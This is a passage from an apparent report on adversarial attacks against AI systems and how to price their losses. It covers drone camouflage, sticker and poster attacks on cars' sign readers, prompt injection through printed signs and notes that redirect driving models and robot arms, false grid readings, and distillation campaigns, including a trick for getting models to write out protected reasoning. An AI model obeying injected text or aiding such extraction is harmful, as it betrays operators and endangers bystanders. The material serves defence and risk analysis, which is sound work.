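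Retraining can also put civilians at risk, because Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians use. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses must not extend the category to school buses. A model retrained to classify stranger-looking trucks as military may also misclassify more civilian trucks, so camouflaging military trucks can endanger civilians.

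### What DARPA's programmes set out to do

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on these attacks. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, began because most defences worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. Its researchers wanted defences that would stop whole categories of attack. Partway through, DARPA (2021) reported that developers often believed a defence would work widely, then found that it failed when the attack changed slightly. The programme released free testing tools, including deliberately broken defences for researchers to practise on.

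In March 2024 a DARPA official, Matt Turek, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports the speech but gives no success rates for the defences. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. Outsiders can judge GARD's testing tools more easily than its defences.

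The second programme, SABER, started in 2025 and moves the tests outdoors. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that earlier experiments mostly took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider several sensors at once and will receive varying amounts of information about its target. That should make the tests more realistic than ones that aim a pattern at a single camera.

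DARPA's *SABER* says attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA seems to mean attacks computed with knowledge of a model. Tyres and stripes also count as evasion, and Russia has used them in war.

Bastian, who manages SABER, planned to score the red team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the θs are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the goal was for R to be 40% higher in the last of four experiments than in the first.

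The score can hide an attack's effect on the mission, which is what a commander most needs to know. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack with P at 0.5 and both T and C at 0.8 scores 1.54. If the team halves the time and cost, the score rises by 44% to 2.22, although the vehicle goes no slower. In the slides, 1/R is a stand-in for security risk, yet it falls as the attackers improve, so a lower number means more danger. For the drone, performance under attack is defined as the rate of *failed* missions. Taken literally, the formula would then give the red team a lower score for a better attack. Reporting the speed or mission success rate with and without the attack avoids these problems.

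SABER was still adding contractors in 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so the full results may not come before 2028. They won't cover language models that summarise intelligence, because the exercises focus on models that classify what their sensors detect.

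### Why not just jam the drone?

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a printed pattern is interesting only if it beats the cheap camouflage and decoys that armies already have. Russia, for example, has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which requires no knowledge of anyone's model. But General David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff, has said that an inflatable F-35 fools nobody unless it also imitates the activity around a real aircraft. An army that wants to stop a drone today would probably still start with jamming, and an intruder in a military network could do far more damage than altering a few images would.

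Jamming, however, is the reason some drones are getting more AI. In SABER's second exercise, the developers use AI to let a drone finish its mission after jamming has cut off the pilot. But then no person can notice that the odd striped object is a truck. As jamming becomes more effective, more drones will have to fly themselves, and an enemy will gain more by fooling them.

Cheap methods such as jamming look like the bigger threat to a drone with a human pilot. The argument for robustness is much stronger for a drone that chooses its own targets, but other defenses may be worth buying before a more robust model. A thermal camera forces the enemy to disguise heat as well as appearance, and faster retraining shortens the time each disguise works. SABER won't show how attacks on the model compare with jamming, because it doesn't cover the effects of ordinary jamming and hacking.

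### Five seconds to decide

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. With the US-made Hornet, the operator reportedly selects an object and the drone then attacks it without further steering. AI may have flagged the object first. One person could supervise several of these drones at once.

Human review protects people the model has wrongly marked as targets, provided the operator has a clear picture and enough time. It doesn't help when the model fails to flag a truck, because the operator may never look at the truck. An operator watching six drones that each flag an object every 30 seconds has only five seconds per decision.

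More time might not be enough to catch a misleading intelligence summary. In the intensive-care experiment described earlier, a malicious assistant misled specialists working in their own field. A drone operator can look at the picture, but an analyst who wants to check a summary has to read the original messages, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Analysts could read the originals for any report that might lead to a strike or an alert and accept more risk for the rest.

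### Rules for testing and buying

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and realistic tests against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. Those tests should include countermeasures such as tyres and paint. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 adds a security policy for the Pentagon's AI systems, covering threats such as tampering, model extraction and prompt injection, and orders a framework of security requirements for contractors.

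Other pressures make slow testing harder. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, the newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, but each SABER exercise takes nine months. In May 2025, the defence secretary also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, one of SABER's partners, by about half, to 46 people.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officials responsible for AI risks. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy calls for shared testing arrangements across the alliance. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. These documents assign duties but leave the acceptable failure rate to each project. A buyer who wants a set failure rate has to write it into the contract. The contract also needs to specify the threat model, the sensors and distances to test, and how quickly the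 supplier must retrain the model after a new disguise appears.

### Measuring the harm

Money measures only part of a military loss, so planners also count missions, people and time. Suppose an army wants to destroy 20 trucks with drones that cost $6,000 each, the reported price of a Hornet. If half the drones hit, the army needs 40. The cost per engagement is $6,000, and the cost per destroyed truck is $12,000. If striped paint cuts the hit rate to 40%, the army needs 50 drones, and the cost per destroyed truck rises to $15,000.

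The extra $60,000 is trivial in a war. But if the army has only 40 drones, it destroys 16 trucks instead of 20, and the loss in mission success is the four additional loads of ammunition that reach the front. If the factory delivers five drones a week, the ten extra drones would take two weeks to arrive, and that delay may matter more than their price.

Replacement time matters for the model too. A disguise that defeats a model may immediately work against every drone that uses it, and keep working until the retrained version is ready, whereas a shell that fails affects only one shot. During Moore's six months, the army would need another way to find those targets, such as human pilots or scouts.

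Casualties need separate estimates for the army's own troops, the enemy and civilians, because a change to the model can move harm from one group to another. Lowering the detection threshold may save soldiers by catching more disguised trucks, but it may also kill more civilians. Putting a dollar value on each death and reporting only the total would hide that trade-off.

Loss of confidence is harder to measure, but an army can get some evidence of it by recording how often crews switch off or override a system, and what happens when they do. If two bad failures persuade a unit to stop using its scout drones and send soldiers to look instead, the attack has succeeded even on days when the model would have worked. An enemy might get the same result just by spreading a convincing story that the drones can be fooled.

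## How do the risks differ for vehicles, power grids and sellers of AI?

Drivers can be injured, and electricity customers can lose power, when software they have never heard of fails. Unlike an army at war, which expects attacks and plans to lose some equipment, they have not planned for these losses. A company that sells AI faces another kind of loss, because a competitor can copy its product without damaging it.

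### Road signs and real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Later tests showed that an attack's success on one car is a poor predictor of its success on another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using public models and drove each car past the signs. In the original papers, such attacks worked on models they were not designed on 51.6% of the time on average. The overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%, and 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and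 car failed in all three runs.

The other two combinations worked every time. Both were among the six attacks on one car's stop-sign reader. Nothing else failed against any attack, so the 6.67% average does not describe any of the cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the low overall rate has to do with how cars store signs. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after seeing it for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign, an attack must work at every moment when the car could read it. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car gets n separate chances to read the sign and the attack works with probability p each time. The chances of success are then

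hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. A sticker meant to hide a real sign must work all ten times, so one that works 90% of the time on each chance succeeds on only 35% of drives. A false sign has to fool the car only once, so one that works 20% of the time on each chance succeeds on 89% of drives. The real gap is probably smaller because successive video frames look alike. Memory also can't fully explain why some cars resist these attacks, since the car that the stickers fooled does store stop signs, and the one car that doesn't store them resisted all six attacks.

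False signs worked much more often in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tested printed posters that a car detects as a road sign but most people don't. Of 121 people shown pictures of the designs, only 21% saw a real sign. On two production cars from leading brands, the attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

The researchers worry that a false 5 km/h limit could make a car brake suddenly and be hit from behind. However, in the tests on production cars, someone in the back seat only checked whether the sign appeared on the display. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a main road will probably ignore it. A car that adjusts its own speed is in more danger, unless it also compares the sign with a map.

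Better training may help vehicles read altered signs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign. Ordinary models read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and specially trained ones in 12 of 16. This is weak evidence because the 16 cases are four models tested on the same sign from four distances, and nobody designed the bars to defeat the new training.

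A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put up a poster that only machines misread, and it might stay up for weeks. Stealing the sign would also work, but that would endanger human drivers too, so someone would soon report it missing.

### Written signs that give orders

Some experimental robots and cars use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text and writes a plan for other software to carry out. Anyone who can put words in front of the camera can attempt a prompt injection. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told a driving model to go straight, but a billboard read "TURN RIGHT" and the model planned a right turn. The test used edited photographs of streets and did not involve driving a car.

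In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the wording, colours and placement that made signs best at misleading AI models. A sign reading "Proceed" failed to make a driving model ignore pedestrians in the road, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. Their signs worked in up to 95.5% of tests on a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% on a driving system and 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land. The rate reached at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. The attacker couldn't see inside the model but knew its standing instructions.

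Ordinary notes worked less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put 20 different printed notes on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave photographs of the scene to three models and recorded which item and basket each model chose. The notes got the result the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models are old by late 2026. These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do to these models, because they average good and bad notes and an attacker would use the best one.

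More detailed instructions from the robot's owner didn't help. Gemini's failure rate rose from 21.3% with a simple command to 41.2% when the command spelled out the sorting rule. Blanking out all text in the picture stopped every attack, and telling the model to ignore written instructions stopped 75% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

Unlike a fruit-sorting robot, a car needs to be able to read. In another of the edited street scenes, an unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. If a carmaker blanked out all text, its cars would always make that mistake. The car therefore has to judge which writing is official, and attackers can imitate official writing.

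### After a crash

When an attack causes a crash, the injured person suffers the first and worst loss. The carmaker's losses can far exceed the cost of one crash, because every car with the same software may have the same weakness, and the carmaker may have to recall them all. A regulator may also suspend a driverless taxi company's licence until the company can explain what happened.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit first. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Nobody had attacked the taxi, but a crash caused by a false sign could also lead to a suspension and recall. If a company has 1,000 taxis that each earn $300 a day, a 30-day suspension costs it $9 million in revenue, even if only one taxi crashed. A later section covers liability for injuries.

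### False readings on a power grid

A power company must keep supply equal to demand from second to second. It uses models to predict demand, find faults and spot unusual readings, and an attacker who can falsify the readings can cause errors in all three tasks.

Suppose a model's demand forecast rises by 100 megawatts for each degree of summer heat, and an attacker makes tomorrow look three degrees cooler than it will be. The power company schedules 300 megawatts too little and has to start reserve generators. If these cost an extra $150 per megawatt-hour and run for five hours, the company loses 300 × 5 × $150, or $225,000, but there is no outage. An outage would happen only if the shortage exceeded the reserve, perhaps because a large power station broke down the same afternoon.

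A fault-detection model looks for signs such as a jump in current when a tree touches a line. False readings can hide a real fault, so equipment keeps overheating, or imitate one, so the operator disconnects a healthy line.

An anomaly detector learns how readings normally fit together and raises an alarm when they don't. Suppose a substation's meters show 100 megawatts arriving on one line and 60 and 40 leaving on two others. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 120, the totals no longer match. If the attacker also raises the 60 to 80, the totals match again. As with loan applications, a competent attacker keeps the false data consistent with the rules that real data follow, which on a grid are the laws of physics. An attacker can also try to poison a detector that keeps learning from recent data, by shifting the readings slightly each week until the detector treats the drift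 as normal.

The public evidence for attacks on machine learning models in power grids comes from simulations and laboratory equipment, not from working grids. No well-documented blackout began with someone fooling such a model. Simulations can show that a false reading gets past a detector, but they often leave out the engineer who would phone the substation to check it.

Real attackers have used more direct methods. In December 2015, intruders in Ukraine took over grid operators' computers and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Someone who can change several meter readings at once already has extensive access to the network and may also find it easier to open a breaker. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but these false readings deceived operators and conventional software,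 not a trained model.

A customer who steals electricity has easier access because the meter is in the customer's own building. The theft succeeds only if the company's detection model fails to flag the false readings. This is ordinary fraud, with much smaller consequences than a blackout.

### Relays and safety valves

Physical protections limit the damage a fooled model can cause. A protective relay measures the current on its own line and opens a breaker when the current gets too high, whatever a model in the control room predicts. In a factory, a spring keeps a boiler's safety valve closed until the pressure reaches a set level. A valve set to open at 13 bar will do so even if the operator's screen falsely shows 10 bar.

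These devices often save equipment by causing an outage. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Many relays are also small computers, and an intruder may be able to change their settings. In 2017, malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia targeted the safety controllers. These devices therefore protect a company best when they take no instructions from the network that carries the readings.

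If protection fails, the power company may wait a year or more for a new large transformer. An outage can also cost others more than it costs the company, which might lose $20,000 in unsold electricity while a cold-storage business loses $500,000 worth of food. Hospitals and water pumps depend on the same supply. A power company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on prevention.

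### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does this without permission, it is model extraction. The original model keeps working and its owner may collect fees for the queries, but the owner's lead over the competitor shrinks.

The leading American laboratories now say competitors are committing this kind of theft on a huge scale. Raff and colleagues had considered it unrealistic, partly because they thought a copy would never be better than the original.

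In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic returned to the subject in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company now accused seven laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A busy company's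 software could easily send the resulting average of roughly 850 requests a day per account, so checking accounts one at a time might reveal little.

OpenAI made a related accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company describes attempts to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the hidden working behind an answer. A competitor can learn more from this working than from the answer alone. OpenAI sends it to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The attackers took the encrypted working from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption.

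According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users during a surge in July. It didn't say how many succeeded.

### How strong is the case?

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China has rejected the wider American claims and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also reports that American companies have themselves trained models on pirated books and scraped web pages.

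Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. The US government does support the accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports an official warning about six Chinese companies.

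The large-scale querying probably happened, but how much it improved the competitors' models is much less clear, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what a competitor learned. Anthropic says the traffic also included nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers, which Moonshot sent to Claude, passing off the answers as Kimi's.

When a competitor copies an AI model, the seller's loss depends on how much sooner that competitor catches up. Suppose a new model earns an extra $200 million in profit each month until a competitor matches it. If copying shortens that lead from nine months to six, the seller loses $600 million, whatever the model cost to train. Investors also lose money if they paid for a longer lead. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead as it prepares to sell shares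 to the public.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources say the safeguards pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's models, but nobody has published evidence for this. Copiers can also buy records of other customers' conversations, which limits on suspicious accounts would not prevent.

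### A detector anyone could buy

Cylance sold anti-virus software that used machine learning to detect malicious files. To avoid blocking legitimate programs, the product had a list of features associated with trusted software. In 2019 researchers reverse-engineered the product, found the list, and added text from it to malicious files. The extra text didn't change what the files did, but the detector classified them as safe.

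The researchers reported the weakness, and no criminal use has been confirmed. Raff and colleagues advise against robust models but make an exception for anti-virus software, and in this case they found few other defences that would have worked. They also note that researchers had used nearly the same trick on spam filters years earlier.

Keeping the model on the seller's own computers doesn't always solve the problem. In another case that Raff and colleagues review, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from information the filter left in emails, then used the copy to work out how to evade the original. In security software, extraction can therefore expose the customers as well as the seller.

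### One weakness, many customers

A bypass for a popular product may work against everyone who uses it. Suppose 5,000 companies each have their own detector, each detector has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs $50,000. In a typical year, about 50 companies suffer a failure, and the total loss is $2.5 million. Now suppose all 5,000 buy the same detector, also with a 1% chance of failing each year, and attackers exploit the failure everywhere. The average loss is still $2.5 million a year, but it now comes from a $250 million loss about once every 100 years. A loss that large might bankrupt both the seller and its insurer.

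Attackers would rarely reach every customer before the seller sent out a fix, and one update to a shared product can protect everyone. This helps most when the seller hears about the weakness before criminals do, as Cylance did.

Buying from two sellers helps only if their products fail in different ways. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, by Radanliev, Santos and Maple, lists similar design among the factors that determine how well an attack transfers between models. In July 2026, researchers found that a company's weaker model would write out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, the method worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies blocked it. The sticker attacks on cars, by contrast, mostly failed to transfer. A buyer should therefore test a backup product with the attack that defeated the main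 one.

### The three cases compared

The table combines the evidence above with some judgement, especially about attackers' motives and how long detection takes.

| | Vehicles | Power and industry | Sellers of AI and security software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Vandals, extortionists, people staging crashes | Hostile states, extortionists, customers stealing power | Competitors copying a model, criminals studying a product |
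| What fails | Sign reading, or a plan based on written signs | Demand forecasts, fault detection, alarms | The seller's lead, or malware detection for many customers |
| How soon someone notices | A crash at once, its cause perhaps weeks later | A shortage within a day, slow drift perhaps after months | Copying within hours or after months, a bypass perhaps only after a break-in |
| Who pays | Injured people, carmakers, taxi companies | Power companies, their customers, nearby businesses | The seller and its investors, or customers whose protection fails |

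## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of loss?

Suppose a tester gets past a card company's fraud model in 40% of attempts. To work out what that could cost, the company also needs to know how many fraudsters will use the method, how long they will get away with it and how much they will steal each time. The simplest approach only ranks the possible attacks, which avoids most of these questions. With more information, the company can assign a cost to each mistake the model makes, or estimate how much the company might lose in good years and bad ones.

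"Risk" has a narrower meaning in machine learning theory, which can confuse a buyer. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's adversarial risk as the probability that it makes a mistake under attack. The paper calculates upper and lower limits for this probability from the training data alone, so the developer doesn't need a separate test set. If a supplier advertises an adversarial risk of 5% in this sense, the figure is an error rate and doesn't measure how much the buyer could lose.

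### Ranking attacks from 0 to 10

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automated the ranking for people who know their own system well but don't know the research on attacks. FRAME gives each attack a score from 0 to 10 in five steps:

1. The system's owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. The answers become numbers between 0 and 1. They describe how easily this attacker could do things like alter the training data, and how severe each kind of failure would be.
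2. For each attack, the software multiplies the scores for everything the attacker would need. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, takes logarithms and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. This gives the attack's feasibility.
3. The software looks up the attack's success rate in a database of published experiments. If none closely matches the owner's system, it averages looser matches and gives the closer ones more weight.
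4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood for each version, then combines the two versions.
5. It multiplies the combined likelihood by the attack's impact and by 10.

Suppose the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 70%, so its likelihood is 0.56. The physical version has a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 30%, so its likelihood is 0.06. The likelihood that at least one works is 1 − (0.44 × 0.94), or 0.59. If the impact is 0.9, the attack scores 5.3.

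The printed formula for impact can't be right. It multiplies the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm an attack causes, but according to the text, impact increases with severity and with the number of harms. For an attack that causes two harms, with severities of 0.9 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. An attack with the maximum severity would have no impact. Subtracting the product from 1 gives 0.95, which fits the text and matches the way FRAME combines digital and physical likelihoods. The "1 −" is probably missing only from the paper and not from the software, because the published rankings put the failures that owners feared most near the top. Anyone who builds a version from the paper will need to correct the formula.

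FRAME's adjustment for adversarial training also counts the success rate twice. It multiplies an attack's old score by the success rate after training, but the old score already includes the success rate before training. Suppose training cuts the success rate of a purely digital attack from 80% to 30%. A score of 6 should fall to 6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 2.25, but FRAME would reduce it to 1.8. If training left the success rate at 80%, the score should stay at 6, but FRAME would reduce it to 4.8.

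### Did the rankings make sense?

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems from different organisations. The systems score customer reviews for an online shop, detect malicious email, steer traffic in a mobile network, rank the quality of images, direct a satellite's beams and judge whether products are relevant to a search. For the review system, the attacker posed as a buyer, and the highest-scoring attack (5.98) was to submit many versions of a review and learn which ones the system displayed prominently. Attacks that slow the system down scored less than 3. The owners agreed with this ranking because false reviews would damage the shop's credibility, whereas users would soon notice a delay.

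Three specialists in adversarial attacks rated the rankings' overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the specialists saw FRAME's answers before giving their own opinions, and the owners who judged the rankings had also filled in the questionnaires. Nobody compared the rankings with attacks that later happened, or with a list that a competent security engineer could have written quickly. The specialists also noted that the questionnaire doesn't ask whether the owner would notice an attack that needs a large number of queries.

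The success rates come from academic papers, 56% of them about computer vision. A language model extracted the figures, and the researchers found an average accuracy of 80% when they checked 50 records by hand. Even a correctly extracted figure may not apply to a product in use, as the tests of traffic-sign stickers on commercial cars showed.

A score of 6 also doesn't mean twice as much risk as a score of 3. If three attacks have raw feasibilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the logarithms turn these into 1, 0.5 and 0. The attack that is a tenth as feasible as the easiest one therefore gets half its score, and the hardest attack on the list gets 0. The easiest attack always gets 1, even on a system where every attack is difficult, so scores for different systems aren't really comparable.

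FRAME can help decide which five attacks to study first. But it covers only whether an attacker could succeed, not how many attackers will try, and nobody can convert its scores into euros.

### Putting a price on each mistake

A fraud model can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive (FP) is an honest payment that it blocks, and a false negative (FN) is a fraud that it lets through. If c_FP and c_FN are the costs of one mistake of each kind, then

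cost = c_FP × FP + c_FN × FN.

In *SecureBank* (2025), a fraud model caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and blocked 34 honest payments. The paper assumes that a missed fraud is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cost of 34 × 1 + 13 × 50 = 684 units, where one unit is the cost of one false alarm. If a false alarm costs the bank €4 in staff time and lost goodwill, the total is €2,736. If an attack doubled the missed frauds to 26, the cost would rise to 1,334 units, or €5,336.

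The same two costs show how suspicious a payment has to be before the bank should block it. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because the bank regrets blocking only an honest payment. Allowing it costs p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 50, the bank should block any payment with a fraud risk above 1 in 51, or about 2%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives this rule. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, so the threshold rises to 80%. Both papers put the cost of a false positive in the numerator, which confirms that Baviskar's earlier fraction is inverted.

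The threshold can also differ for each payment. If a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud costs the amount stolen, the bank should block a €2,000 payment once the risk of fraud reaches 0.25%, but a €20 payment only once it reaches 20%. Fraudsters who notice this will make smaller payments.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, which means that of all the payments it gives a 2% risk, about 2% are fraudulent. An attack can destroy this calibration. Suppose the model gives 1,000 payments a risk of 1%, and ten of them are fraudulent, which matches the estimate. Fraudsters then learn to disguise 40 more payments so that the model gives them a risk of 1% too. Now 50 out of 1,040 are fraudulent, or 4.8%. With a threshold of 2%, the bank should block the whole group, but the model still gives each payment a risk of 1%, so they all go through.

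Baviskar measured this effect on loans. Under the white-box attack, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates grew from about 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The threshold with the lowest cost also rose, but a bank shouldn't copy that change, because the study's attack didn't imitate real fraudsters, who only want to look safe. A lower threshold may be the best response to them, as in the example above.

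*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns against relying on a fixed threshold when a model's probabilities are unreliable, and examines letting the model pass uncertain cases to a person. This should help with naturally ambiguous cases, but the model may not flag a well-disguised fraud as uncertain.

Instead of using the formula, a bank can try every threshold on past payments and choose the one that costs least, as *SecureBank* does. To allow for attacks, it could add attacked payments to the data. It would then have to decide how many to add, which depends on how often fraudsters will use the attack.

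### Frequency times size

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, starts from frequency. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the most mature attempt to bring an insurer's kind of calculation to cyber risk. In its simplest form, it uses three numbers:

annual loss = attempts per year × share of attempts that cause a loss × average loss.

*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) describes the shorter version of the calculation, which multiplies the loss from one event by the number of events expected in a year. The result is the expected annual loss, which is the average across possible years.

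A test result helps estimate the middle number, which FAIR calls vulnerability or susceptibility. FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes this number as depending on the strength of the company's controls, so an attack success rate is only part of it. In the invoice example at the start, the clerk's telephone calls lowered the susceptibility from 90% to 4.5%, so entering 90% would overstate the loss twentyfold.

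The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has produced a version for AI called FAIR-AIR. According to the Institute, a company first identifies how AI exposes it to risk, then chooses specific scenarios, estimates their frequency and size, ranks them and decides what to do. A working group developed FAIR-AIR after members complained that AI risk was so hard to manage that they had to refuse new projects. The FAIR Institute's *CISOs Have an AI Problem. Here's the Way Out* reports that the group linked FAIR-AIR to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, so a company can start from an attack listed there.

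To estimate the size of a loss, the company adds up several kinds of cost. FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* lists fines and lawsuits, lost revenue while a system is down, the engineering work of replacing a compromised model, and the advantage a competitor gains from stolen data. The list helps a company that would otherwise count only the stolen money, but it doesn't show how often each scenario happens. The company still has to find that out or guess.

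### A card issuer's €1.8 million

An invented example shows how much the loss estimate depends on these guesses. A card issuer faces 50,000 attempted frauds a year, averaging €120 each. Its model blocks 90% of them, so it loses 5,000 × €120, or €600,000 a year. In a test, a new evasion attack reduces the share blocked to 60%.

If every fraudster used the attack all year, 20,000 frauds would succeed and the issuer would lose €2.4 million, €1.8 million more than usual. The actual loss would be lower, because not all fraudsters would know the attack from the start of the year and the issuer would respond before the year ended.

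Suppose instead that fraudsters use the attack in 20% of attempts, and that the issuer fixes the weakness after three months. The attack then affects 2,500 attempts. An extra 30% of them succeed, so the issuer loses 750 × €120, or €90,000.

That calculation assumes the fraudsters make their usual number of attempts. A method that works 40% of the time instead of 10% is worth using more often. If they make ten times as many attempts, 10,000 of the 25,000 succeed and cost the issuer €1.2 million. The issuer would have lost €30,000 to these fraudsters anyway, so the extra loss is €1.17 million.

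| What happens | Attempts using the attack | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| All fraudsters use it all year | 50,000 | €1,800,000 |
| One in five attempts, for three months | 2,500 | €90,000 |
| The same fraudsters try ten times as often | 25,000 | €1,170,000 |

The test result is identical in every row. The issuer now has to judge how likely each case is. It rules out the first row and estimates that in any year there is a 75% chance of no episode, a 20% chance of the €90,000 case and a 5% chance of the €1.17 million case. The expected annual loss is

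0.75 × €0 + 0.20 × €90,000 + 0.05 × €1,170,000 = €76,500.

The average annual loss in this model is €76,500, but the issuer never loses that amount in any single year. It loses nothing in three years out of four and more than €1 million in about one year in 20. Those rare years contribute €58,500 of the average. An issuer with plenty of capital could plan around the average, but one with €800,000 in reserve should pay more attention to the roughly 5% chance of a loss that exceeds its reserve.

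### Ten thousand imaginary years

The issuer doesn't really know that a large episode would last three months or that attempts would rise exactly tenfold. It might be more comfortable with ranges, such as one to five months and five to 15 times as many attempts. These are the extra losses at the ends of those ranges:

| | 5 times as many attempts | 15 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One month | €190,000 | €590,000 |
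| Five months | €950,000 | €2,950,000 |

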